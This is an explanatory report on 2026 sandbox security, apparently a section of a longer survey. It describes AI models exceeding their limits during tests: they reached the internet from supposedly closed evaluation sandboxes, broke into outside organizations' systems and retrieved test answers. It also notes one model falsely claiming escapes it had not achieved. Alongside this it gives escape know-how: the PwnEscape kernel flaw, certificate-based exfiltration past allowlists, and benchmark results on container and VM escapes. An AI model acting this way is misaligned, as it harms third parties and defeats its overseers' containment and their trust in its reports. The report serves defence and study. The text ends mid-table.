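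The top payment was for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Researchers could also report escapes to the host, ways to crash another customer's sandbox, and firewall bypasses, including those that leaked data or stole the credentials the firewall adds. Vercel excluded escapes that went only from the container to the guest. It required a working demonstration on a live sandbox and would not pay for flaws found only by analyzing code.

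The program produced one critical finding, which its discoverer, Yibelo, named PwnEscape. In *PwnEscape*, his account for the security company pwn.ai, he writes that Vercel called the finding the program's most important report. He also submitted a separate bypass of the network limits, which he has promised to describe later. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), relying on another news site, reports that the payment for the critical finding was $50,000.

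The $1 million was a limit on total payments, so it gives little indication of how much Vercel spent. Twenty reports paid at the maximum would have reached the limit. With only one critical finding, reaching it would also have taken at least 38 reports paid at the top of the "high" range.

Vercel said that nobody in the program had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). If the $50,000 figure is right, Vercel paid its top rate for a flaw that did not quite fit that rate's description. That was sensible, because the flaw could plainly have exposed customers' data.

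An earlier Vercel bounty had a very different outcome. In December 2025, after the critical flaw in React that also affected Next.js, Vercel paid researchers to bypass the filter that protects its customers' websites. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports that 116 researchers took part, payments exceeded $1 million, and Vercel updated the filter 20 times in 48 hours. Like a list of forbidden commands, the filter can miss a variation of an attack it would otherwise block. Researchers had fewer variations to try against Vercel Sandbox because a microVM does not have to recognize an attack to stop it.

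### How a late write changed a packet the kernel had checked

A network packet begins with headers, which give its destination and the length of its parts. It usually also has a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that lets the receiver detect damage. Calculating checksums takes time, so Linux can postpone the work or leave it to the network hardware. In the meantime, the kernel stores where to write the result alongside the packet.

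When a virtual machine sends a packet, the guest writes the note that goes with it. Both pass through a virtual network card to the host, whose kernel may have to finish the checksum. A hostile guest can write a note that points to the wrong part of the packet.

The kernel checked the packet's IPv4 header before it wrote the checksum. OpenNET's *PwnEscape* (2026) explains how this order caused the flaw.

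| What the host's kernel does | Ordinary packet | Hostile packet |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the IPv4 header | The stated length is 20 bytes, which is correct | The stated length is 20 bytes, which is correct |
| Writes the postponed checksum | The result goes into the checksum field | The result overwrites the start of the IPv4 header |
| Uses the header's length while splitting the packet | 20 bytes | 60 bytes, which takes the kernel beyond the packet and into other memory |

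This is a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The header was valid when the kernel checked it, but the kernel itself then changed the header and kept using the earlier result. The Linux flaw behind the SharedRoot attack on Claude Cowork had a similar cause. The kernel made a calculation once, and later edits made it wrong.

Yibelo showed three consequences, but only one of them on Vercel's own servers.

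| Result | Where Yibelo showed it |
|---|---|
| Reading about 32 bytes of host memory with each packet | Vercel's live sandboxes, which Vercel confirmed |
| Crashing a host, along with every sandbox on it | His own machines, set up to match Vercel's |
| Running code as root on the host | His own machines |

Thirty-two bytes is less than the 45 that BeyondTrust sent in each DNS lookup, but a program can send packets quickly and for as long as it likes. At an assumed 1,000 packets a second:

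32 bytes × 1,000 packets = 32,000 bytes per second

At that rate, reading a megabyte takes about 31 seconds. The attacker would then have to search it for anything useful, because the leak returns whatever the host has stored beyond the packet.

Yibelo stressed that his escape to root was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment". In *Firecracker VM Escape*, he later reported using the same flaw to run code as root on the host of a Firecracker microVM, the kind of virtual machine that Vercel uses. This makes it more likely that the full attack could have worked on Vercel's servers before the repair, though he has not shown that it did.

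### A virtual machine escape with no bug in the hypervisor

On October 3, Rauch announced a zero-day found through the bounty in KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel, but the flaw was in Linux's networking code. KVM kept the guest's memory separate from the host's, and the virtual network card delivered packets as intended. The host's ordinary networking code processed those packets with full kernel privileges and relied on information that the guest had written.

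Terrarium failed similarly when JavaScript outside WebAssembly acted on the Python code's requests. In both products, the isolation layer worked, but more powerful code on the other side of a permitted connection caused the damage.

PwnEscape shows that a microVM's security also depends on the host's networking code whenever the host kernel handles the guest's packets. A packet that leaves Firecracker's small monitor can enter a much larger body of code, and shrinking the monitor doesn't reduce the amount of that code.

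The flaw also weakens the case for treating Vercel's virtual machine and firewall as separate defenses, because both depend on the same host kernel. An attacker with root on the host could probably switch off the firewall and read the credentials it adds to requests. The firewall would still limit an attacker who had not escaped the virtual machine.

Yibelo found no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox and considered it better protected than the industry norm. The faulty code was part of Linux, and Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026) traces it to version 2.6.27, released in 2008. Vercel pointed out that almost every large cloud uses the same layer of Linux to separate its customers. According to Yibelo, Vercel investigated the flaw independently and warned other affected providers.

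Vercel handled disclosure more openly than Anthropic did with Claude Code's allowlist, but Rauch announced the discovery 12 days before the technical details and the CVE record appeared. During that time, other companies' customers knew that a serious flaw existed but could not tell whether it affected them. The announcement also gave attackers a rough idea of where to look, though not the details that would have made the search easy.

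### The official record and an incomplete repair

CVE-2026-99999 is the real identifier, although it looks like a placeholder. The official record, which Intruder reproduces, gives a publication date of October 15, 2026 and describes the same fault. The Linux kernel's maintainers assigned the number and a severity score of 9.3. When the record appeared, the US National Vulnerability Database had received it but had not finished its own review.

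The record classifies the attack as local, but on a service that rents sandboxes to the public, anyone with an account can run code in a guest. Nobody had reported an attack using the flaw by the time The Hacker News covered it. The kernel's developers say other people have reproduced the flaw independently of Yibelo.

Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the fix. Before the kernel finishes a postponed checksum, it now checks that the guest's note does not point into the IPv4 header. The fix applies this check at five places in the networking code.

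The developers describe it as a "defence in depth measure" and say that a fuller check, made when packets first enter the kernel, still needs work. Until they add that check, a packet with a false note can still get in, and only the checks at those five places stop the kernel from acting on the note. Those checks stop the known attack but may not protect other code that relies on the note.

Checking packets only on arrival would also have a weakness. Yibelo explains that a packet may arrive wrapped in extra headers that the kernel later removes or skips. A position that seems safely past the headers on arrival can then end up inside the IPv4 header. The kernel therefore benefits from checking both when the packet enters and just before the write.

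Vercel's customers did not have to install anything, because Vercel runs the hosts. Companies that run Firecracker on their own servers must update the host's kernel. Updating only the guest images would have fixed the Linux flaw behind SharedRoot but left them exposed to PwnEscape.

### How much of the discovery came from AI

Yibelo's team found the flaw within three days of the bounty's start. The researchers chose to investigate how far a guest could influence the host's kernel without attacking KVM. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reasoning about the kernel's source code, explore possible attacks and challenge their assumptions. A system called Omega-Pwn kept track of ideas, evidence and failed experiments across long sessions. The researchers then tested promising results on real kernels.

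Three days is very fast for a flaw that had been in Linux for 18 years, and the model probably deserves much of the credit for the speed. But the team already had experience with KVM, and its decision to look beyond the hypervisor was crucial. pwn.ai also sells security testing and benefits from publicity for its AI tools. Nobody can say how much the model and the team each contributed without a comparison in which one worked without the other.

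The result therefore only partly answers Rauch's question about frontier models. Vercel's chief technology officer had separately told an open-weight model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, a program that tries many malformed inputs, but it did not escape. Skilled researchers with a stronger model did much better, but the two attempts differed in too many ways to show whether the people or the model was responsible.

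### A certificate that made an approved server contact an attacker's

On October 12, 2026, the security startup AIR published a way to get data out of Vercel Sandbox without leaving the virtual machine or connecting to a forbidden server. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how the researchers passed the data through a server on the customer's allowlist.

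A server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and a program connecting to the server can do the same. A certificate may include web addresses where the recipient can find more information, such as whether the issuer has withdrawn it. A server that follows one of these addresses contacts a destination chosen by whoever made the certificate.

AIR's researchers made a certificate that caused an approved server to send a request to a server the attacker controlled. The stolen data probably left inside an address of this kind, much as BeyondTrust wrote data into domain names.

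| Connection | Who makes it | What Vercel's firewall sees |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to approved server | Hostile code | A permitted hostname |
| Approved server to attacker's server | The approved server | Nothing, because the traffic never passes through Vercel |

AWS's DNS channel worked the same way, since AWS's own resolver contacted the attacker's server on the code's behalf. AWS could fix its resolver, but Vercel does not control the servers on its customers' allowlists, and any of them might contact addresses listed in certificates.

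AIR co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak "very hard" to patch and said Vercel had asked for time because it was unclear how a fix would work. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Nobody had reported a fix by early December 2026. AIR found no sign that anyone had used the leak, but Hoffman could not rule it out and said the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time.

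Vercel could fix this by having the firewall decrypt every permitted connection, as it already does when it adds a credential. The firewall would then make its own connection to the approved server, and the hostile certificate would probably never arrive. But the firewall would have access to all of Vercel's customers' web traffic, and programs that use a certificate to log in would stop working. A customer can already have the firewall decrypt traffic to a single domain by adding a rule for it, which may close the leak there and limit both drawbacks to that domain.

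The bounty's rules counted sending data out past the firewall as a break in the network boundary, even if the virtual machine was not breached. That makes it hard for Vercel to argue that the firewall did what its documentation describes by limiting the hostnames that a sandbox connects to. Customers also set up an allowlist to keep their data from reaching strangers, and this leak could still expose it to them.

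Until Vercel has a fix, the safest policy for code that handles private data is to deny all traffic. Each domain on the allowlist adds a server that might relay data. If the code needs a connection, a short list of servers that the customer runs, or whose certificate handling the customer has checked, is safer than a wildcard covering servers that nobody has checked.

### What two weeks of attacks can measure

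A successful attack in a bounty is strong evidence of a flaw, because the researcher has to make it work. Vercel required live demonstrations, which kept out reports of flaws that might not be exploitable. Such reports are common now that AI tools can produce plausible ones with little effort. But the rule is hard to apply to the worst flaws. Crashing one of Vercel's hosts would have taken down other customers' sandboxes, so Yibelo had to demonstrate the crash and the escape to root on copies.

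A bounty that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. The PwnEscape flaw had been in Linux since 2008, so a similar contest a year earlier could have ended without a critical finding. A contest's result depends on who enters, what tools they have and where they look.

The OpenAI research that Kovacs describes suggests how much a short contest can miss. It found 948 flaws at a total cost of about $1.2 million, slightly more than Vercel's prize pool. The flaws let a user who is already on a Linux system become root, which is different from escaping a virtual machine, so they don't imply that hundreds of escapes remain to be found. But Vercel's hosts run Linux, and the research shows that Linux contained far more exploitable flaws than public reports had suggested.

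Repeated finds can help to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws and another, working independently, finds 8, of which 4 are the same. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If it found 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total:

8 ÷ 0.4 = 20

Together, the teams have found 14 different flaws, so about 6 remain. These numbers are invented, and the method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Both teams tend to miss the difficult flaws, so the real number remaining is usually higher. Even so, customers would learn more from a company that published how often researchers reported the same flaw than from one that published only its total payments.

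The size of the payments also affects which flaws people report to a bounty. Vercel's payments reflected the harm to Vercel, but PwnEscape also threatened many other cloud providers. A working escape from their virtual machines could be worth far more than $50,000 to a criminal or a government. Someone with such an attack might have kept it or sold it elsewhere, and the bounty's results would not have shown this.

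If the leak AIR found was as old as Hoffman believes, it was probably open during the two weeks when Vercel was paying for reports of this type of flaw. Either nobody reported it, or somebody did and Vercel had still not closed it by October. Either way, customers could not have treated the end of the bounty as proof that the firewall kept data in.

The contest also didn't test how customers configure their sandboxes. Researchers had to get around a policy to earn money for a network escape, so reaching the network from a sandbox with no policy earned nothing. A customer who leaves the network open while an agent handles private files is exposed even if Vercel's code has no flaws, and can find that out only by checking their own configuration.

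## Failures of evaluation sandboxes at AI laboratories in 2026

AI laboratories regularly test new models before release by telling them to attack a target inside a sandbox. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had reached the internet from environments that should have been closed, and had broken into other organizations' systems. A security startup reported a milder case involving a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

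### Why a closed test still needs services

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require the model to exploit a software flaw. Laboratories switch off the filters that would normally block such work, because the filters would hide the model's real ability. Preventing harm then depends on the sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls the practice safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

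A completely sealed sandbox would make a poor test environment. A model that writes a Python program usually needs libraries, and if it can't install them, the result depends on which ones were already on the machine. The agent also needs a way to reach the model that directs it. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for several laboratories, argues in its statement *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some exercises also need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet.

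For libraries, the usual compromise is a package proxy inside the laboratory's own network. When a program in the sandbox requests a library, the proxy supplies a stored copy if it has one. Otherwise, it downloads the library from the public registry, stores a copy and passes the library on. The sandbox never connects to the internet, but the proxy does, and code in the sandbox influences what the proxy requests.

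### The package service in OpenAI's sandbox

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that models being tested on ExploitGym had gotten online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines as a proxy. The models then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find solutions to the test.

Artifactory had internet access "for the limited purpose of downloading and installing packages", according to OpenAI's August account. The flaw let code in the sandbox make Artifactory send requests to other destinations. This is server-side request forgery, the same kind of flaw that could have exposed credentials on AWS's AgentCore. In OpenAI's slightly different first account, the models moved through its research network from Artifactory until they reached a machine with internet access. The August account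 is probably more reliable because it followed a longer investigation.

OpenAI's technical report, also from August, shows that container isolation had failed too. Each test ran in a container, but models gained root on the virtual machine underneath. OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked direct connections from that machine, as intended, but models could bypass them through Artifactory.

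OpenAI had earlier warnings about Artifactory, although this flaw was unknown. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorized internet access. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI found that someone had used a different flaw to take over Artifactory with administrator rights. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the vulnerable paths, limited the requests that sandboxes could send, removed a login that many sandboxes had shared, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Security tests resumed on July 7, with Artifactory still reachable and connected to the internet. Models were online again the next day.

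Hugging Face published its own reconstruction of the incident on July 28. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI security, called it extremely detailed but noted that OpenAI had yet to explain how the models left its sandbox. Hugging Face could see only what reached its servers, so the evidence about the escape comes mainly from OpenAI. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's. Their dates are consistent. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) puts the first action that Hugging Face recovered at 02:28 UTC on July 9, shortly after OpenAI's date for the renewed internet access.

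The models also used sandboxes belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company that rents sandboxes to developers. The customer had published an address that let anyone on the internet run code in them without logging in. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the company's own isolation had held, which makes this a misconfiguration by the customer.

### Closing the routes through other services

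The flaw in Artifactory was dangerous because the sandbox could reach Artifactory, which had internet access, and repairing the flaw would not have changed that. As Dubach put it, "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." OpenAI's technical report similarly concludes that removing a sandbox's direct internet access is not enough if the sandbox can reach a service that has it.

OpenAI therefore changed more than the package service. It now uses technical controls to block high-risk code from reaching the internet, directly or through another system, except for a cached service that some workflows need. Such code must now run in a virtual machine instead of a container. Two sets of network controls apply, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster, and sandboxed code should not be able to change either. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing each service that sandboxes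 can still contact. In August, it said that much of this work was under way and that some research could not resume until the work was done.

A stricter way to provide libraries is to copy an approved set of packages onto a server with no outgoing connection. Hostile code might still take over that server, but it would gain no route to the internet. However, a test fails if it needs a package that nobody copied in advance, which is a problem for people who run thousands of tests on short deadlines.

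### An open connection at Irregular

Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and, on July 30, reported three incidents involving six runs. In these incidents, Claude models reached the internet from environments built by Irregular and then broke into three organizations' systems. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was on "due to a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", so the models did not have to exploit a flaw to get online.

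Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and disclosed it in September. The connection had therefore been open in at least one test six months before either company noticed.

Irregular confirms that internet access was on by mistake and reports a second error. Its engineers had invented a company name for one exercise and checked whether the company existed, but missed a little-known website with that name. Models that couldn't reach the practice target sometimes attacked the real website. Irregular attributes this to "human oversight". It now plans to recheck names before every run, since anyone can register a matching domain after the exercise is written.

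The two companies disagree about the extent of the problem. Irregular says it came from a single scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and only one depended on the shared name. Irregular's description fits that incident well but doesn't explain the others, beyond a general remark that most of the problems came from controls on internet access.

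In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and said it was not a "sandbox escape". That is true only in the narrow sense of the term, because the model should have been offline and still attacked an outside service.

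Willison (2026), in *5th August 2026*, quotes a post in which OpenAI says that its models also got online through Irregular's misconfiguration, and that one exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. The three laboratories' disclosures are therefore evidence of a single supplier's mistake that none of the three caught.

Trying to load a web page from inside the sandbox before the test would have shown that the connection was open. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the environment's configuration. It now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution and tell the model what it must not do. A model with no legitimate way to finish is more likely to look for a solution outside the sandbox.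 "You should not access the internet" remains a clear instruction even if someone has left the connection on, which would make "You do not have internet access" false.

### The disputed setting in the Kimi K3 test

Moonshot's model Kimi K3 escaped its sandbox while the US startup Frontier Security was testing its defensive security skills with Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. Frontier, not Moonshot, reported the incident. After escaping, the model retrieved answers to the problems it was supposed to solve. According to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, it did not hack any outside website or service.

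The incident involved no unknown software flaw, but Callahan reports a dispute over its technical cause, which concerns Inspect's default network isolation. The framework's developers share the responsibility if the default left a route open, while the mistake was Frontier's if its own configuration opened the route. Moonshot had no control over the setting either way, so the incident reveals little about Moonshot's own sandboxes.

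### Inference servers as a route out

An inference server runs a model and answers requests from other programs. In August 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI models, found that an inference server would fetch web addresses for a sandbox that was otherwise offline.

This can happen because many inference servers let a program send a link instead of an image, then download whatever the link points to. If the server has internet access, code in the sandbox can choose an address for it to contact, and that address can carry stolen data, as BeyondTrust's DNS lookups did. Developers add image links as a convenience for ordinary users, who could have downloaded the picture themselves, but the feature becomes a flaw when the program sending the link is not allowed online.

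The repair went into common inference software, so it can protect operators other than Prime Intellect, but only if they install the new version. It's also sensible to block the server's own outgoing connections. Otherwise the sandbox depends on the software checking every kind of link correctly, and a similar check failed in Claude Code's proxy.

The finding matters for Anthropic's new rules, which allow a test environment only one outside connection, to the model's API. The exception is reasonable because the agent cannot work without the model, but it is safe only if the API server does not contact other systems on the sandbox's behalf. A laboratory can remove the need for the exception by running the agent loop outside the sandbox, so that the code inside has no connection to the model that it could misuse.

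### Whether it was all misconfiguration

Anthropic wrote in July that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Incidents elsewhere had more varied causes.

| Case | What opened the environment | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests | Unknown flaws in a package proxy that had internet access | Software bug, made serious by a design decision |
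| Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI tests at Irregular | An internet connection left on | Misconfiguration caused by human error |
| Frontier's test of Kimi K3 | A network setting | Misconfiguration, with responsibility in dispute |
| Prime Intellect's inference server | A server that fetched links for an offline sandbox | Unsafe feature in the software |

UK AISI, the institute that develops Inspect, reported that its security monitoring had flagged data leaving one of its test systems on July 28. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access to make the test realistic, so no closed environment had failed.

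"Misconfiguration" describes OpenAI's ExploitGym incident least well. The models got out through a bug in JFrog's product, and OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. But OpenAI had also chosen to put a large, complicated service between untrusted code and the internet, and it kept that arrangement after finding the service compromised on July 5. OpenAI's emphasis on unknown flaws is accurate, but it draws attention away from that decision.

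### What the models' abilities contributed

Irregular says its incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities, because the website had weak security and most leading models would have found it easy to break into. Anthropic's account supports this, since Claude relied on basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Kimi K3 is further evidence that exploiting an open connection doesn't take much skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by NIST, the US standards agency, rates its hacking skills well below those of the strongest models, yet the model found and used the leak. UK AISI has also found that advanced models can reliably escape sandboxes with common misconfigurations when told to try.

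The models' ability mattered much more in OpenAI's case. Finding unknown flaws in a commercial product without its source code takes specialist skill. A weaker model in the same sandbox would probably have installed its packages and stayed inside. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its controls had reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The same proxy, with the same settings, could have been an acceptable risk with earlier models and an unacceptable one with these.

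In September, after studying the incidents further, Anthropic revised its July explanation of why Claude attacked real organizations. It had originally said that Claude thought they were part of the exercise. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless about the harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* nevertheless summarized the new assessment by saying that the environment had misled the model and "the model believed it", which is close to the explanation Anthropic had just withdrawn.

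Later experiments support the revised view. Anthropic recreated the fault in a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its public products. Both results come from artificial reruns, and Anthropic is cautious about applying its figures to the real world. Still, changing the model or its instructions would have made little difference if the sandbox's faults were the whole explanation.

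Anthropic still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The two conclusions are compatible, because each incident required both a gap in the isolation and a model that would use it. The gap matters more to sandbox builders, who have to plan for hostile code anyway, while the model's judgment matters more to a laboratory deciding whether to release it, because customers will run it in places with worse isolation.

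Rare misbehavior is a poor reason to tolerate an opening. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it runs thousands of them before each release. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000 and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 runs would be:

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could have prevented most incidents like its own, but that this may change as models improve. Anthropic now asks its partners to let the model under test try to break the sandbox first, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This checks the sandbox against the abilities of the model it has to contain, and a laboratory has to repeat the check for each stronger model.

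## Experiments on which containers and virtual machines hold

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to let a model try to break its sandbox before they rely on the sandbox. In March 2026, researchers at UK AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, a public benchmark that can run such an attempt safely. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results.

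### A container inside a virtual machine

A model that breaks out of an ordinary container reaches the tester's own computer. SandboxEscapeBench puts the container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws and hides a short text in the virtual machine's file system. A model that escapes the container can read the text but is still inside the virtual machine, which the tester can delete.

The model gets a command line inside the container. It is told that this is an authorized exercise and that it has to escape, but not how. An attempt counts as a success only if the model submits the exact hidden text. This rule was useful because DeepSeek-R1 wrongly claimed success in 87% of its failed attempts.

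The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that Marchand and colleagues planted in one of three layers.

| Layer | Tasks | Examples of planted weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration, the software that manages many containers | 4 | An account with too many permissions; flaws in management tools |
| Runtime, the software that starts each container | 8 | Privileged mode; access to Docker's socket; a writable host folder; old flaws in runc |
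| Kernel | 6 | A shared view of the host's processes; old flaws in Linux |

Eight of the 18 tasks rely on misconfigured settings or permissions, and the other ten use software flaws with CVE identifiers dating from 2016 to 2024.

Models also found four escape routes that the benchmark's builders had not planned. Two used the virtual machine's default login, which anyone can look up. The builders specialize in sandbox security, but they noticed this misconfiguration only because a model used it.

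### Success by difficulty

Marchand and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need to complete them, and two other experts broadly agreed with the ratings.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, each escaping in about half of their attempts. Both succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks rated 3, and neither solved a task rated 4 or 5. Opus 4.5's results on the easiest tasks follow from these figures:

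- All 18 tasks: 49% of 90 attempts ≈ 44 escapes
- The seven tasks rated 3: 40% of 35 attempts = 14 escapes
- The six tasks rated 1 or 2: 44 − 14 = 30 escapes in 30 attempts

The easiest tasks include containers with privileged mode or an exposed Docker socket, which developers often set up for convenience. Many attempts cost about $1. A container with either setting therefore offered practically no protection from the best models of late 2025.

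The runtime layer was the weakest, since none of its tasks was rated above 3. Three of the four orchestration tasks and two of the six kernel tasks were rated 4 or 5, so the two leading models never solved them.

Some low scores reflect refusals as well as lack of skill. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts, far fewer than the older GPT-5. It used language typical of a refusal in about 46% of attempts and stopped early in 92% of its failures. An attacker who could get past those refusals might do much better with the same model.

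### Newer models and a larger budget

Within two months, Marchand and colleagues had tested newer models. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once and succeeded in 76 of its 90 attempts (about 84%). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in roughly two-thirds of theirs.

The improvement is partly due to a larger token budget. The newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times as many as the earlier ones, and the original experiments had shown that success rises with the number of tokens. The results therefore don't show how much better Mythos Preview is than Opus 4.5 with the same token budget.

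All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures came after it crashed the container or the virtual machine around it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would alert the operator and stop the attack. This rule is reasonable for a company that watches for crashes, but a service that automatically restarts crashed sandboxes might give the attacker another attempt.

### What planted weaknesses cannot show

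Every container in the benchmark can be escaped, so the results show whether models can exploit an existing weakness. They don't show how many real containers have one, or whether a model could escape from a container with no known weakness. The benchmark also leaves out active monitoring and attacks on the hypervisor. One model has now solved every public task, so those tasks can't show whether later models are better, though the researchers keep a private set.

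The same attacks are less effective when each container runs in its own virtual machine. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports that the company's own product, which isolates containers this way, blocked 16 of the 18 attacks outright. Edera says its product mitigates one of the other two, a kernel attack. The last relied on a host folder that the operator had shared by mistake. Edera has an obvious interest in a good result, but this last exception is believable because code inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine could also reach whatever the host had shared.

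### Three rounds against an ordinary virtual machine

In August 2026, a Trail of Bits researcher tested the kind of virtual machine he normally used as a sandbox, without planting any weaknesses. He told GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from it. The virtual machine ran on QEMU, a full-featured virtual machine monitor, and Linux's KVM hypervisor. The host, his development machine, ran Debian 12, an older release of the Linux distribution.

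After each success, he updated the host and let the model try again.

| State of the host | Flaws the model used | State of the fixes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing recent kernel updates | CVE-2026-53359, known as Januscape | Available from Debian but not installed | The host froze before the escape was complete |
| Latest kernel offered for Debian 12 | Two flaws in libslirp, a library that connects virtual machines to a network | Published by libslirp's developers but missing from Debian 12 | Escape |
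| QEMU and libslirp rebuilt from the newest source | Four flaws, in QEMU, KVM and libslirp | Three previously unknown; one fixed in the newest Linux but not in Debian's kernel | Escape |

The researcher counts the frozen host as an escape because he has no doubt that the model would have succeeded with more work. If the freeze is not counted, the model escaped twice.

He also kept Debian's kernel for the final round, although he built QEMU and libslirp from the newest source. Two of the four flaws were in that kernel, and Linux's developers had already fixed one of them. The newest kernel would therefore have stopped this attack, although the model might have found another.

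### The delay between a fix and its installation

A fix protects a system only after several parties have acted. The software's developers first change their code. A distribution such as Debian then decides whether to backport the change, meaning to copy it into the older version it supplies. Finally, the administrator installs the update, and a kernel update usually takes effect only after a restart.

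Januscape worked because the researcher had not installed the update, although the flaw had been public for a few weeks. No attack code was public, but the model wrote its own and tried it within about an hour. An administrator who installs updates once a month could leave a host exposed for weeks to an attack that a capable model can prepare in an hour.

The libslirp flaws were still exploitable because Debian 12 supplied an old version of the library. An administrator who installed every Debian update would still have been exposed. One of these flaws had no CVE, and Trail of Bits says Debian's kernel lacked a fix in the final round because nobody had recognized the bug as a security problem. Users could get the disputed silent fixes to Claude Code by updating, whereas on Debian 12 a missing security label could keep a fix from reaching users.

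A model can also quickly search thousands of published code changes for flaws to attack, including changes that nobody labeled as security fixes. Trail of Bits therefore recommends a distribution that supplies new versions quickly. Faster updates shorten the delay before fixes arrive, but they don't protect against previously unknown flaws, and the model found three of those in current software.

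Removing features and restricting programs can protect against flaws that nobody knows about in advance. The model found a memory error in QEMU's display code that had no fix at the time, but couldn't use it because the researcher had turned the display off. AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what each program can open, stopped another attempt through the host's print server.

Configuration also affected who could reach CVE-2026-74580, a Linux flaw that Tencent found with help from AI. The flaw had existed for about nine years and, in one setup, let a guest write into the host's QEMU process. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) reports that any user could reach it on four of the five distributions Tencent tested, only because those distributions let everyone use a device the attack needed. Stricter permissions on that device would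 have kept ordinary users from reaching the flaw years before anyone fixed it.

### One machine and one tester

Trail of Bits' result is strong evidence that a current model can escape from this kind of virtual machine. It provides little information about how often that would happen, because the researcher used one model on one computer and did not repeat the rounds.

Some conditions helped the model. The researcher started it outside the virtual machine, so it kept its notes and continued working when the virtual machine crashed. Starting there probably also made it easier for the model to learn which software the host ran. The researcher had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, though the model's attempt to exploit such flaws was too unreliable to use. He also restarted the host by hand when it froze. An operator who hadn't ordered the attack would have treated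 the freeze as a warning.

Starting the model outside the sandbox resembles how some products work. The local version of Cowork, for example, runs the agent loop outside the sandbox that runs the code.

When the same model attacked Firecracker, it did not escape, but it froze the host by exploiting kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed. On a host serving customers, the missing updates would have caused an outage.

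### Misconfigured and hardened containers side by side

In December 2026, the security company Escape compared a flawed container with a hardened one, meaning one stripped of unnecessary rights and connections. Neither SandboxEscapeBench nor the Trail of Bits test made this comparison. Escape's researcher Arnaud Fanthomme described the test in a Help Net Security article that Escape sponsored. No fuller study appears to be public.

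Escape built 11 containers. Nine each had a misconfiguration, from privileged mode to subtler permission mistakes. The other two were controls that Escape considered secure: a hardened container run by runc and the same container under gVisor. Four Anthropic models tried to read a file on the host, with a budget of $2 per attempt. As in SandboxEscapeBench, they were told that the exercise was authorized and they had to escape.

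| Model | Eight main misconfigurations | Ninth misconfiguration | Hardened containers |
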